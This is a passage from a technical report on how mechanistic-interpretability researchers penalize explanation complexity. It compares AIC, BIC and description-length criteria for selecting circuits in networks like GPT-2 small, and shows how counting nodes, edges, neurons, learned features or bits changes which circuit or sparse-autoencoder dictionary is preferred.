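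NML can also distinguish between models with the same number of parameters. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* reports an experiment with two laws of perception, Stevens's and Fechner's, which have two parameters each. The experimenters generated small samples from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to them. Stevens's law fitted better in 67% of the trials, although it was the wrong one, because it can fit more patterns. NML penalizes it more for this flexibility, while AIC and BIC penalize both laws equally. However, the sum in NML is hard to compute. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes that it requires finding the best fit for every possible data set, which is infeasible for deep networks.

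### Two circuits, two winners

Suppose a researcher uses 1,000 prompts to compare circuit S, which has 10 components, with circuit T, which has 14. When applying the formulas to circuits, it is natural to let k be the number of components. For ln L, we can use minus the total divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the network's, which differs from ln L only by a constant that is the same for all candidates. Suppose this value is −520 for S and −512 for T. If the fit per prompt stays the same, using 2,000 prompts doubles both values.

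| Criterion | S | T | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC, 1,000 prompts | 1,060 | 1,052 | T |
| BIC, 1,000 prompts | 1,109.1 | 1,120.7 | S |
| AIC, 2,000 prompts | 2,100 | 2,076 | T |
| BIC, 2,000 prompts | 2,156.0 | 2,154.4 | T |

Dividing the AIC and BIC scores by 2n puts both in the familiar form of average misfit plus λ times complexity, with λ = 1/n for AIC and λ = (ln n)/(2n) for BIC. T's four extra components reduce average misfit by 0.008, or 0.002 per component, so each criterion selects T over S when its λ is below 0.002. At 1,000 prompts, λ is 0.001 for AIC and 0.0035 for BIC, so AIC selects T and BIC selects S. At 2,000 prompts, BIC's λ has fallen to 0.0019, and it selects T too. The switch from S to T comes at 500 prompts for AIC and at about 1,886 for BIC.

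At 1,000 prompts the criteria disagree because they serve different purposes. BIC is consistent. AIC's strength is in estimating a regression function, the curve that relates one quantity to another, where its worst-case error shrinks at the fastest rate any method can achieve. Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no consistent criterion can also have this second property, which largely rules out a single penalty that serves both purposes.

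The conflict already appears with two candidates, a line with its slope fixed at zero and a line with an estimated slope. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and the squared inputs average 1. Including the slope then lowers −2 ln L by n times the square of the estimated slope. AIC includes the slope if this reduction exceeds 2, and BIC does if it exceeds ln n. When the true slope is zero, AIC still includes it by chance in about 16% of samples, whatever their size. BIC does so in about 0.9% of samples at n = 1,000, and less often as n grows.

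But the rising hurdle also excludes real slopes. If the true slope is 0.05 and n is 1,000, BIC sets it to zero in about 85% of samples. The squared error in those samples is 0.0025, compared with an average of 0.001 if the slope is always estimated. With a million data points and a slope of 0.003, BIC omits the slope about three times in four, and the squared error is then nine times the average from always estimating it. The ratio can be even worse in larger samples. Every consistent criterion has this weakness, because consistency requires a hurdle that rises without limit.

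The smaller model can even predict worse in the long run. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* constructs pairs of regression models in which the one with more parameters predicts new data better, yet BIC and related criteria select the smaller one with a probability that approaches 1.

Some methods compromise between AIC and BIC. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) proposes first checking whether the data look as if one of the candidate models were true, then using BIC if so and AIC if not. Grünwald and Roos describe a "switch distribution" that achieves "almost the best of AIC and BIC"; Yang's theorem rules out fully achieving both. A researcher who uses these methods still has to say whether the penalty is meant to improve prediction or to find the true model.

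### The complete network as a candidate

The number of patients limits n in a drug trial, but an interpretability researcher can generate another 1,000 prompts from a template in seconds. BIC's choice between S and T therefore depends on when the researcher stops generating prompts. Neither the network nor the researcher's aim gives a reason to stop at 1,000, so the choice fails the standard of objectivity this report began with.

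Adding prompts doesn't settle the choice in favour of T, because the complete network is also a candidate and eventually scores better. Its output has zero divergence from itself, so its ln L is 0 for any number of prompts. If S and T come from GPT-2 small and we count heads and MLPs, the complete network has k = 156. At 1,000 prompts its AIC is 312 and its BIC is 1,077.6, both lower than the scores for S and T. With a finer unit, this takes more prompts. If the 10 and 14 components in S and T were edges, the complete network would have about 32,500 edges, and its BIC would be lower than T's from about 410,000 prompts.

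If a circuit diverges from the network by some average amount per prompt, its total misfit grows in proportion to the number of prompts, n. AIC's penalty stays constant and BIC's grows only with ln n, so with enough prompts, any fixed difference in average fit outweighs any fixed difference in size. As n grows, BIC moves towards the smallest candidate that matches the network exactly, which excludes components that never affect the output on those prompts. In a language model, though, most components probably shift the output a little, so the smallest exact match is likely to include most of the network.

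The MDL tutorial describes the same thing in curve fitting. If the data follow an exponential function and the candidates are polynomials, MDL selects polynomials of higher and higher degree as the data accumulate. The tutorial does not treat this as a problem, because it defends simplicity as a strategy for small samples and not as a claim about how the world works. An interpreter who can generate as many prompts as they want does not have to work with a small sample.

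We could exclude the complete network from the candidates or cap the size of a circuit. The criterion would then tend to select the best-fitting circuit below the cap. That circuit may be perfectly good, but its selection depends on the cap, and the statistical theory doesn't determine where to set it.

It is also hard to justify using BIC to find a true circuit behind noise, because the components outside the circuit S don't behave like noise. Noise averages out when we repeat a measurement, but a component outside S makes the same contribution each time the model gets the same prompt. If that contribution shifts the output on prompts of this kind, more prompts make the shift more evident. A researcher may have a good reason to ignore it, as Wang and colleagues did when they chose mean ablation for the IOI task, but their reason came from their research question and could not have come from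 an information criterion.

Another problem with the formulas is that k doesn't count the same thing in a circuit as in a regression. AIC corrects for the inflated fit that comes from tuning k parameters to the sample. A circuit's weights come from the network's training, and nobody adjusts them to the interpreter's 1,000 prompts. If a researcher names S and T in advance, neither one's fit to the prompts is inflated, so the reasoning behind AIC doesn't justify a penalty.

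NML gives the same result. Grünwald and Roos point out that a model containing a single distribution, like the coin with a fixed bias, has complexity zero. A circuit with frozen weights is such a model, and so is the whole network, so NML selects whichever fits best. Deep learning researchers usually replace NML with prequential coding, which encodes each answer using the model's current prediction, then trains the model on that answer before going on to the next. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) use it to study fine-tuning in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They favour it partly because the number of parameters in a neural network is an unclear guide to its effective complexity. But a frozen circuit isn't trained on the answers, so its prequential code length is just its misfit, with no complexity penalty.

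### Overfitting to a prompt set

However, researchers usually search for a circuit rather than specifying one in advance, and the search can overfit. Of the roughly 10⁴⁷ possible circuits in GPT-2 small, some will match the network on a given set of prompts by chance.

MDL penalizes this by the number of bits needed to specify which candidate was selected. Suppose the code first states the circuit's size, using the same number of bits for every size, and then identifies one set of that size. Identifying S, with 10 components out of 156, takes 50.6 bits, and identifying T, with 14, takes 64.8. T is therefore selected only if it saves more than 14.1 bits on the data. On 1,000 prompts it saves 11.5, so S is selected. T is selected from about 1,230 prompts, so the penalty in this two-part code is between those of AIC and BIC.

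Under the same code, the complete network needs no description beyond its size, because there is only one way to choose 156 components out of 156. This is right for a penalty against overfitting, since nobody can overfit by choosing the whole network, but it would look absurd for a penalty meant to favour small explanations.

Overfitting to prompts is still a danger, since circuits found on one version of a task often fail on another. The direct remedy is to test the circuit on prompts that the search never used, including some of a somewhat different kind. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's rubric for judging methods of explanation, a method gets the lowest mark for fruitfulness if it is checked only against the data it already has. Testing on new prompts doesn't require a preference for small circuits. If T still fits better than S on the new prompts, then its four extra components were not just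 fitting quirks of the original ones.

The statistician's reasons for a penalty apply when prompts are scarce. An investigator might have only 30 logged cases of a harmful answer that nobody can reproduce. A search over 10⁴⁷ circuits will find many that fit those cases perfectly, and there are no further cases to test them on. A penalty on the search is then sensible, for the same reason as in a drug trial. Most published circuits, however, including the one for IOI, come from tasks for which anyone can produce thousands of prompts.

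### Other reasons to want a small explanation

AIC and BIC let λ shrink towards zero as prompts accumulate, but a penalty for the effort of understanding each component should stay constant, because that effort doesn't shrink with more prompts. Suppose a researcher fixes λ at 0.005 per component. S then scores 0.52 + 0.05 = 0.57, T scores 0.582 and the complete network scores 0.78. S has the lowest score whether there are a thousand prompts or a billion. A constant λ removes the drift towards the complete network, but the researcher has to justify its value and the unit it multiplies. That justification could appeal to at least three purposes.

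The most common purpose of a complexity penalty is to keep explanations understandable. People can hold only so much in mind, and Gao and colleagues needed about a day to work through each of their small circuits. For this purpose, the right measure is whatever predicts how much effort the explanation takes to understand. That might be its length when written in terms the reader already knows, or the number of interactions the reader has to keep track of, and it need not be the number of components.

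The need to predict a network's behaviour on new inputs favours a small explanation only when running the network is impossible or too slow, because no small circuit predicts the network better than the network itself does. For example, someone might want to predict its behaviour on every input of some kind, when there are too many to run. The amount of work needed to get a prediction from the explanation is then the complexity that matters.

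An engineer who wants to use an explanation for control, for example to remove a behaviour, needs a place to intervene that leaves other behaviours unchanged. A one-line algorithm is of little help if its variables are spread over hundreds of neurons that also do other things, while a complicated algorithm inside a single attention head may be easy to switch off.

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about the models that link features, such as "contains a face", to recorded brain activity. Most studies use linear models, a choice researchers often defend as more interpretable or biologically plausible. *Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022) argues that the permissible complexity depends on the goal. To test whether a brain area carries any information about a feature, researchers can use a model of any flexibility, provided it predicts data it was not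 fitted to. To compare two sets of features, they need a restricted model, because a flexible one could transform the first set into the second and hide the difference. To read off each feature's contribution, they need a linear model with named features. These limits come from the research question, so a larger data set would not remove them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give simplicity a more ambitious role. Their Explanatory Virtues Framework collects properties of good explanations from four traditions in the philosophy of science, and they hold that these properties make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider three of them the most important for choosing between explanations: simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data that were not available when someone devised the explanation) and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would improve

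log(accuracy) − complexity,

where accuracy is the probability it gives to the observed data. This is a penalised likelihood once more, with the choice of complexity measure left open.

The claim about truth is hard to defend when the explanation is the complete network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss the "straightforward explanation", a record of every computation the network performs on an input. It is accurate, causal and falsifiable, and they accept it as a valid explanation but not a good one. They fault it mainly for its complexity, but also because it predicts nothing new. Using the weights instead of the record fixes the second fault, because the weights produce the network's output on every new input. Nobody rejects the weights as false, so if a preference for simplicity rules them out, the reason is that people can't use them.

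Simplicity might still be evidence of truth when two compact explanations fit equally well. Training may favour simple algorithms, and if it does, the network is more likely to have learned the simpler candidate. But that is an empirical claim about training, and it would support only a complexity measure that matches the kind of simplicity training favours. There is no particular reason to think that counting attention heads does this.

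Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three families of complexity measure: parsimony (the number of entities), conciseness (description length) and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program). For example, an attention head that always attends to the preceding token counts as one entity by parsimony. In texts of up to 1,024 tokens, a table of its behaviour with a 10-bit entry for each position takes 10,240 bits. A program that generates the table needs little more than the instruction "subtract one from the position". If the head followed an arbitrary table instead, it would still count as one entity by parsimony, but no program could be much shorter than the table.

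Under their rubric, parsimony is the weakest of the three, because it counts an intricate entity the same as a trivial one and it is often unclear what qualifies as one entity. They do not choose between the other two, and they call the right measure of simplicity for interpretability an open question. They would like the field to settle on one concept so that researchers could compare rival explanations on a common scale of accuracy and simplicity. But if a reader needs a short description and an engineer needs few points of intervention, a single scale will sometimes select the wrong explanation for one of them.

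## Does it matter whether a circuit is counted in nodes, edges or bits?

A researcher who knows why to penalise complexity must still decide what to count. Suppose two circuits, P and Q, reproduce a network's behaviour equally well, so the simpler one is selected. The network has 16 nodes in a fixed order, and edges run only from earlier nodes to later ones, so there are 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 possible edges. Circuit P is a chain of 7 nodes joined by 6 edges. Circuit Q has only 5 nodes, but all 10 possible edges between them.

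| Measure | P | Q | Simpler circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 7 | 5 | Q |
| Edges | 6 | 10 | P |
| Bits, listing the edges | 31.8 | 46.7 | P |
| Bits, naming the nodes, then the edges among them | 29.2 | 12.1 | Q |

Converting both circuits to bits doesn't settle which is simpler, because the answer also depends on which of the two codes is used. The first code lists the edges. There are about 3.65 billion ways to choose 6 edges from 120, so P takes 31.8 bits, the base-2 logarithm of that number. The second code lists the nodes, then the edges among them. For P, there are 11,440 ways to choose 7 nodes from 16 (13.5 bits) and 54,264 ways to choose 6 of the 21 possible edges among those nodes (15.7 bits). For Q, the nodes take 12.1 bits and the edges take none, since there is only one way to choose 10 edges out of 10.

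Both codes assume that the reader already knows the number of nodes and edges. If the codes also state these counts, using codewords of equal length for all possible counts, neither code's ranking of the circuits changes. The counts add 6.9 bits to each circuit in the first code, and 8.5 bits to P and 7.5 bits to Q in the second.

Even researchers who agree to list edges can select different circuits if their description languages differ by one word. Suppose the edge-listing language gains a word for "chain". Each description now starts with one bit to indicate whether a list of edges or a chain follows. Listing a chain's nodes in order is enough to determine its edges, so P's description shrinks to 1 + 13.5 = 14.5 bits. A word for "all connected" would shorten Q's description in the same way.

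| Words added to the edge-listing language | P | Q | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 46.7 | P |
| "Chain" | 14.5 | 47.7 | P |
| "All connected" | 32.8 | 13.1 | Q |
| Both, with two-bit codewords | 15.5 | 14.1 | Q |
| Both, with one bit for "chain" and three for "all connected" | 14.5 | 15.1 | P |

Adding one word to the language eliminates P's lead of about 15 bits. If the language contains both words, the choice of explanation depends on which word has the shorter codeword.

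The purpose of the explanation helps us choose between P and Q only if it is quite specific. Someone tracing how information gets from the first node to the last has one route to follow in P and eight in Q, but someone working out what each node represents has seven nodes to study in P and five in Q. "Understanding the circuit" is too general a purpose to decide between them because it involves both tasks.

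### What the search methods count

Most automated searches count edges. In ACDC, the method that found only half of the OR gate, the threshold for keeping an edge works like a penalty on each edge, as λ does in the selection rule. Chen and colleagues also describe edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect and keeps the edges whose estimates are above a threshold. Edge Pruning and DiscoGP learn a mask over the edges instead. In the edge-listing code, the two nearly separate IOI sheaves would take about 7,200 and 7,800 bits.

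Circuits from different models can rank differently in size depending on whether we compare the number of edges or the share of the model's edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used ACDC to search several models for the circuit that copies a repeated sequence of words. ACDC kept 4.4% of the edges in Pythia-410m and 9.1% in Pythia-1b. Pythia-1b has more parameters but fewer layers and heads, so it has only about 10,000 edges, compared with about 81,000 in Pythia-410m. The Pythia-410m circuit therefore contains about half the share of edges that the Pythia-1b circuit does, but almost four times as many edges (about 3,500 compared with 900).

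Sometimes researchers minimise one quantity and report another. Gao and colleagues report edges but prune nodes because pruning nodes is computationally simpler, and they say that pruning edges directly would be ideal. If the candidates were P and Q, a search that minimises nodes would return Q, and the researchers would report 10 edges even though P has only 6.

The circuits that Gao and colleagues studied by hand show that a circuit's edges to the rest of the network also matter. The quote-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, more than the 7 nodes and 4 edges in a simplified drawing of a circuit that tracks how deeply brackets are nested. However, the quote circuit's four main components have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, while the bracket circuit's six channels have 283. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find the quote circuit by following edges, without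 data from the task, but think this would probably be difficult for the bracket circuit.

### What MIB's curves reward

A search method can return circuits of many sizes, depending on its threshold, so comparing two methods at a single size may be misleading. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, therefore score a method on a whole range of sizes. Let C_k be the circuit that the method finds when it may keep a share k of the model's edges. Let f(C_k) be its faithfulness, rescaled so that the intact model scores 1. The two scores are

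CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. A circuit that outperforms the full model, with f = 1.2, contributes 1.2 to CPR but also adds 0.2 to CMD. A method can therefore score well on CPR by finding the components that help with the task, but to score well on CMD it must also find those that work against the task, like the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. Mueller and colleagues consider both goals valid and recommend CMD for explaining the full algorithm.

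In practice, f is measured at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, the points are joined with straight lines, and CMD is the area between the resulting curve and f = 1. Small circuits have little influence on this area. Suppose one method's circuits fail at 0.1% of the edges and are perfectly faithful from 0.2% upwards, while a second method's circuits fail up to 1% and are perfectly faithful from 2%. In GPT-2 small, the first method needs about 65 edges and the second about 650, but their CMDs differ by less than 0.014. If the first method's circuit at 50% of the edges overshoots slightly, to f = 1.1, its CMD rises by 0.04 and the second method scores better. CMD is reasonable for judging a search method across sizes, but poor for identifying which method finds the smallest faithful explanation.

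To compare circuits made of nodes with circuits made of edges, MIB needs an exchange rate. It defines size as

|C| = Σ (share of u's neurons that belong to the circuit), summed over the circuit's edges u → v,

and treats including a node as including all its outgoing edges. If a circuit contains half of a component's neurons, each of that component's edges counts as half an edge.

Under this rule, a node in an early layer adds more to a circuit's size than one in a late layer, because it has more outgoing edges. In the usual graph of GPT-2 small, each head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. A head in the first layer therefore has 409 outgoing edges: three to each of the 132 heads in later layers, one to each of the 12 MLPs and one to the output. A head in the last layer has two. Ten first-layer heads have a size of 4,090, compared with 20 for ten last-layer heads.

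Node circuits do badly on the benchmark. For IOI in GPT-2 small, attribution patching has a CMD of 0.03 when it ranks edges and 0.38 when it ranks nodes, where higher is worse. Mueller and colleagues think the likely reason is that the benchmark counts each node as many edges. If it measured size in nodes, an edge circuit that touches nearly every head would count as large. Converting nodes to edges is a sensible convention, but nothing about GPT-2 requires it. Later competitors accepted the convention. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that teams improved their scores mainly by combining several methods and by filtering out components with unstable effects.

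### Heads, neurons and learned features

The same behaviour can have a circuit of a few attention heads or of several hundred neurons. Researchers can also build circuits from features learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Many researchers turned to learned features because they believed single neurons were too hard to interpret and circuits of neurons would be too large.

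*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, from the AI research lab Transluce, tests the second belief. The task was subject-verb agreement, for example continuing "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". To find how many units it took to recover the behaviour, the researchers ranked the units of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the others to their average values.

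Circuit size depended heavily on where in the MLP block the researchers measured values. An MLP block computes the activations of its neurons, then multiplies them by a matrix to produce the output it adds to the residual stream. Circuits made of single activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of single entries of the output, although both describe the same computation. The researchers think this is because the block's nonlinear function acts separately on each activation but not on each entry of the output, which encourages the model to give individual neurons a role. Earlier studies had compared learned features with the outputs instead of the activations, which made neurons look much worse than they are.

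With integrated gradients, a common attribution method, circuits of learned features were still somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons. A newer method, RelP, closed the gap and reached near-perfect faithfulness with about 200 neurons. Part of the apparent size difference therefore came from the search method. A published circuit size is only an upper bound on the smallest faithful circuit in that unit, so comparing sizes across two units also compares how well the methods search each one.

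Counting learned features is also a problem because an SAE reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly, leaving an error term. In the Transluce comparison, as in earlier work, a circuit could include this error term as a node. It then counts as one node, just as a single feature does, even though it stands for everything the SAE fails to capture at that point.

Counting edges makes the neuron circuits look much less compact. In a separate test, the researchers started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, removed the weakest connections, and found that they needed about 100,000 edges for faithfulness above 80%. Most of these edges must lie outside the 200-neuron circuit, because 200 neurons form only 19,900 pairs. The edge count also reflects the larger starting set and how the method ranks connections. Still, researchers who reported only neurons would describe the behaviour as sparse,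 while those who reported only edges probably would not.

Grouping neurons changes the count again. The researchers traced a circuit of 257 neurons to see how Llama answers that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. They selected 23 of these by hand because their descriptions were especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups, with names like "Texas" and "say a capital". Amplifying or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. The explanation most people would remember has six parts, but the circuit still includes the other 234 neurons.

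The better unit may depend on what the circuit is for. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares whole components (heads and MLP blocks) with neurons on six tasks. For each prompt, the researchers took the highest-ranked 10% of units as the circuit. They then measured the share of that circuit made up of units that appear in the circuits for at least half of the same task's prompts. With one attribution method, the median share was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons.

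But the component circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. With the same attribution method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating circuits from other tasks. The gap was much larger for neuron circuits. In this case, neither unit serves every aim. Someone who wants a single description that covers most prompts has a reason to count components, while someone who wants to disable one task without harming others has a reason to count neurons.

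### Networks trained to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network being explained rather than the unit used to count its circuits. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted text equally well. At any given level of performance on the test tasks, the sparse model's circuits had on average about one-sixteenth as many edges.

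This is strong evidence that training can make circuits simpler by edge count, but the count exaggerates or understates the gain depending on what one has to understand. If 16 neurons each read from the same 16 channels, there are 256 edges. If each neuron reads from only one channel, the number of edges falls 16-fold to 16, but there are still 32 nodes to interpret. Gao and colleagues found that, besides having fewer edges, the sparse circuits have nodes that often correspond to simple concepts, such as whether a quotation mark is single or double.

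A circuit's edge count can also fall while the number of bits needed to describe it rises. Gao and colleagues point out that specifying which weights are nonzero takes roughly log N bits for each nonzero weight, where N is the total number of weights. If a model has four times as many weights but the same number of nonzero ones, each takes about two more bits to locate. Yet enlarging the model this way reduced the number of edges in its circuits. With invented numbers, a circuit might shrink from 100 edges at 20 bits each to 95 edges at 22 bits each, which would lengthen its description from 2,000 bits to 2,090.

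The 16-fold difference is between two networks, so it doesn't help us choose between explanations of the dense one. Replacing dense models with sparse ones is impractical because a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for the same ability. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In early tests, changing a concept in the sparse model shifted the dense model's output in the expected direction. A circuit in the sparse model could help to explain the dense one, but its edge count doesn't include the bridge.

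The unit can be as small as a single weight. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, unlike those in dense models. It also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Adding up the sizes of separate circuits would count such a weight several times, while a description of the whole model would include it once.

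### How the ablation method changes the fit

Choosing between nodes and edges affects a circuit's measured fit as well as its size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* takes lists of the edges that ACDC found in all five versions of the copying task and scores them in two ways. The strict test keeps only the listed edges intact. The lenient test, which the paper describes as standard practice, keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge on the list. Accuracy was 0.22 to 0.85 higher under the lenient test, depending on the model. A researcher who reports the lenient score with the number of listed edges is therefore understating the size of the circuit that achieved that score. MIB avoids this by counting all the edges that a node circuit keeps.

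In 2024, Miller and colleagues identified six choices in any ablation experiment, including what to ablate, what to replace it with and whether to treat every token position alike. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. They also found that the IOI circuit's score was substantially higher when they calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages than when they averaged the logits first. Some prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits and the formula divides by a number close to zero.

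Miller and colleagues also showed that a search method can appear to fail because it uses a different ablation method from the one used to define the correct circuit. Conmy and colleagues had tested three search methods on tiny compiled transformers, and none had fully recovered the correct circuits. Those circuits contained the edges that matter under zero ablation, but the search methods used resample ablation or an approximation to it. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and redefined the correct circuits as the edges that matter under resample ablation, all three methods recovered them perfectly.

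The same dependence appears in MIB, which always scores circuits by replacing activations with those from a fixed counterfactual prompt. For IOI in GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching has a CMD of 0.03 when its search also uses counterfactual prompts and 0.29 when it uses average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since searching with counterfactual prompts is more similar to the test. Fixing the counterfactual prompts makes published scores comparable, but it also partly determines what the circuits explain.

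Small circuits may be especially sensitive to the ablation method. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes further training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer edges, and tests the resulting circuits by replacing activations outside them with those from an altered prompt. With mean ablation instead, a circuit for completing Python documentation in Gemma-3-1B had an accuracy of 0.00, although one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. Ordinary circuits that withstood the change generally kept most of the model's edges. Ablation replaces more of the model when the circuit is smaller, so a penalty on size may favour circuits whose measured fit depends most on the choice of replacement.

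Geng and colleagues found wrong rankings among altered versions of published circuits, and they found them in real searches too. They compared circuits of equal size from four search methods. Under resample ablation, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score reproduced fewer of the model's answers on new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Choosing the higher-scoring circuit in those pairs usually led to only a small loss, averaging 0.9 to 2 percentage points. Under zero ablation, the average loss for one search method rose to almost 12 points.

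No replacement value gave the fewest misrankings on every task. When Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with altered versions of it, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of pairs and zero ablation only 3.9%. On the task about comparing years, where zero ablation had done badly, mean ablation misranked only 1.7%. Changing the formula for faithfulness didn't fix this, since three formulas often all ranked the worse circuit above the better one.

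Some findings hold up under all the replacements tested. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the heads of GPT-2 small by how likely they are to be backups for IOI, using the effect of ablating heads together. The ranking is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every true backup comes before every other head and 0.5 is chance. It scored between 0.941 and 0.974 when ablated heads were replaced with zeros, averages, activations from other prompts or random noise. A ranking based on ablating one head at a time scored between 0.603 and 0.753 with the same replacements, so for this task, whether heads were ablated together or one at a time mattered more than what replaced them.

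## Do sparsity and description length select the same parts?

Attention heads, neurons and edges are defined before anyone tries to explain a network, so a complexity measure can only select among them. Two newer families of methods learn the parts instead. One rewrites a network's activations as combinations of learned features, and the other splits its weights into learned pieces. Both include a complexity penalty in the training objective, so the penalty helps determine which parts they learn. The usual penalty is sparsity, which counts the parts in use on one input. The main alternative is description length, which also includes the bits needed to specify which parts those are.

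### Sparse autoencoders

The learned features that Transluce compared with neurons come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE takes the activations x at one point in a model, such as the 768 numbers per token in GPT-2 small's residual stream. Its encoder computes how strongly each of D features is active, and most of these values are zero. Each feature has a direction, which is a fixed list of 768 numbers. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. The D directions form the dictionary, and D is usually much larger than 768.

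Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × S(f),

where f is the list of feature activations and S penalises having many of them active. This is the familiar rule of misfit plus λ times complexity. The natural choice for S is L0 sparsity, the number of non-zero entries in f. But L0 changes in jumps, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so some SAEs penalise the sum of the activations instead (the L1 penalty), and others simply keep the k largest activations and set the rest to zero (TopK).

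A low L0 can be poor evidence that an SAE has learned the right features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, so that a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE might learn nine features, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. The larger SAE therefore scores better on L0, although its nine features contain no information that the six lack.

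### A dictionary as a code

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose description length as a replacement for L0. They imagine using an SAE to send activations to a friend. The sender transmits the dictionary once. Then, for each token, the sender states which features are active and how strongly. Naming one of D features takes log₂ D bits, and if each activation takes B bits, the message for one token has at most about

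L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits. Among SAEs whose error stays below a chosen tolerance, they select the one with the shortest message. This is two-part MDL, except that they leave out the bits for the dictionary, on the grounds that the sender pays for it once while the messages go on for as long as there are data.

They tried the method on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different widths to the same error on test images, stored each non-zero activation in about 5 bits, and computed the message length from the actual distribution of the activations, which is more exact than the bound. Narrow dictionaries needed many active features per image, and these looked like dots or small fragments of digits. The widest dictionaries needed few active features per image, but the features looked like whole digits copied from the dataset, and identifying the active ones took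 so many bits that the messages grew longer again. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest messages, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

Minimising L0 would have selected near-copies of whole digits, whereas minimising description length selected strokes, which most people would prefer. But the evidence comes from one dataset of small images, and the judgement that strokes are the better parts is based on visual inspection.

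### The cost of the dictionary

For GPT-2 small, Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three codes, all with B = 7. An open-source SAE with 65 active features out of 25,000 needs 1,405 bits per token. The dense code, which sends the 768 activations directly, needs 5,376. The sparsest, a "one-hot" code, has a dictionary entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so only one feature is active at a time. They give its length as 13,993 bits.

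Their own formula gives a different figure for the one-hot code. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so log₂ D is 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999, and the code needs 1 × (7 + 1,999) = 2,006 bits. The published figure equals 7 × 1,999, so they appear to have multiplied where the formula adds. With the correction, the one-hot code still needs more bits than the SAE, but less than half as many as the dense code.

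A bigger problem is that the one-hot dictionary needs entries only for the texts in the data, not for every possible text. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs on 300 million tokens. A dictionary that stores the activations for each of those tokens has 300 million entries, and specifying one takes about 28 bits. The table also includes the bits needed to store the dictionary, at 7 bits per number, divided by the 300 million tokens.

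| Code | Message, bits per token | Dictionary, bits per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with 65 of 25,000 features active | 1,405 | 0.4 | 1,405 |
| Dense code | 5,376 | 0 | 5,376 |
| One entry for each token in the data | 35 | 5,376 | 5,411 |

If we leave the dictionary out of the description length, the code that memorises the data is by far the shortest. Including the dictionary makes this code slightly longer than sending the activations directly. The argument for omitting the dictionary assumes that its size stays fixed as the data grow, which is true of the SAE but not of a dictionary that gains an entry with every token. An MDL criterion that omits the dictionary therefore needs some other rule against memorising.

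When description length includes the dictionary, whether it favors adding a feature depends partly on how much text the researcher has collected. Suppose an SAE can describe activations related to Albert Einstein either by combining four features from a dictionary of 2,304 or by using one feature from a dictionary of 49,152. Ignoring the strengths of the features, identifying the four takes about 45 bits and identifying the one takes about 16. A new dictionary entry takes 5,376 bits, so an Einstein feature shortens the total description only if it appears more than about 185 times. The selected degree of a polynomial can similarly depend on the number of data points.

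### Splitting one feature into several

A broad feature in a small SAE often becomes several narrow ones in an SAE with a larger dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. Some splitting is useful, but earlier work also found dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. Ayonrinde and colleagues analyse splitting with two features, A and B, that are either on or off. An SAE can learn just these two and represent an input with both by adding their directions, or it can learn three features that are never on together: "A only", "B only" and "both". The two SAEs produce the same approximation x̂.

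The three-feature dictionary always has the lower L0, because an input with both A and B activates one feature instead of two. To compare the bits, we need the average cost of saying whether a feature with probability p is on:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

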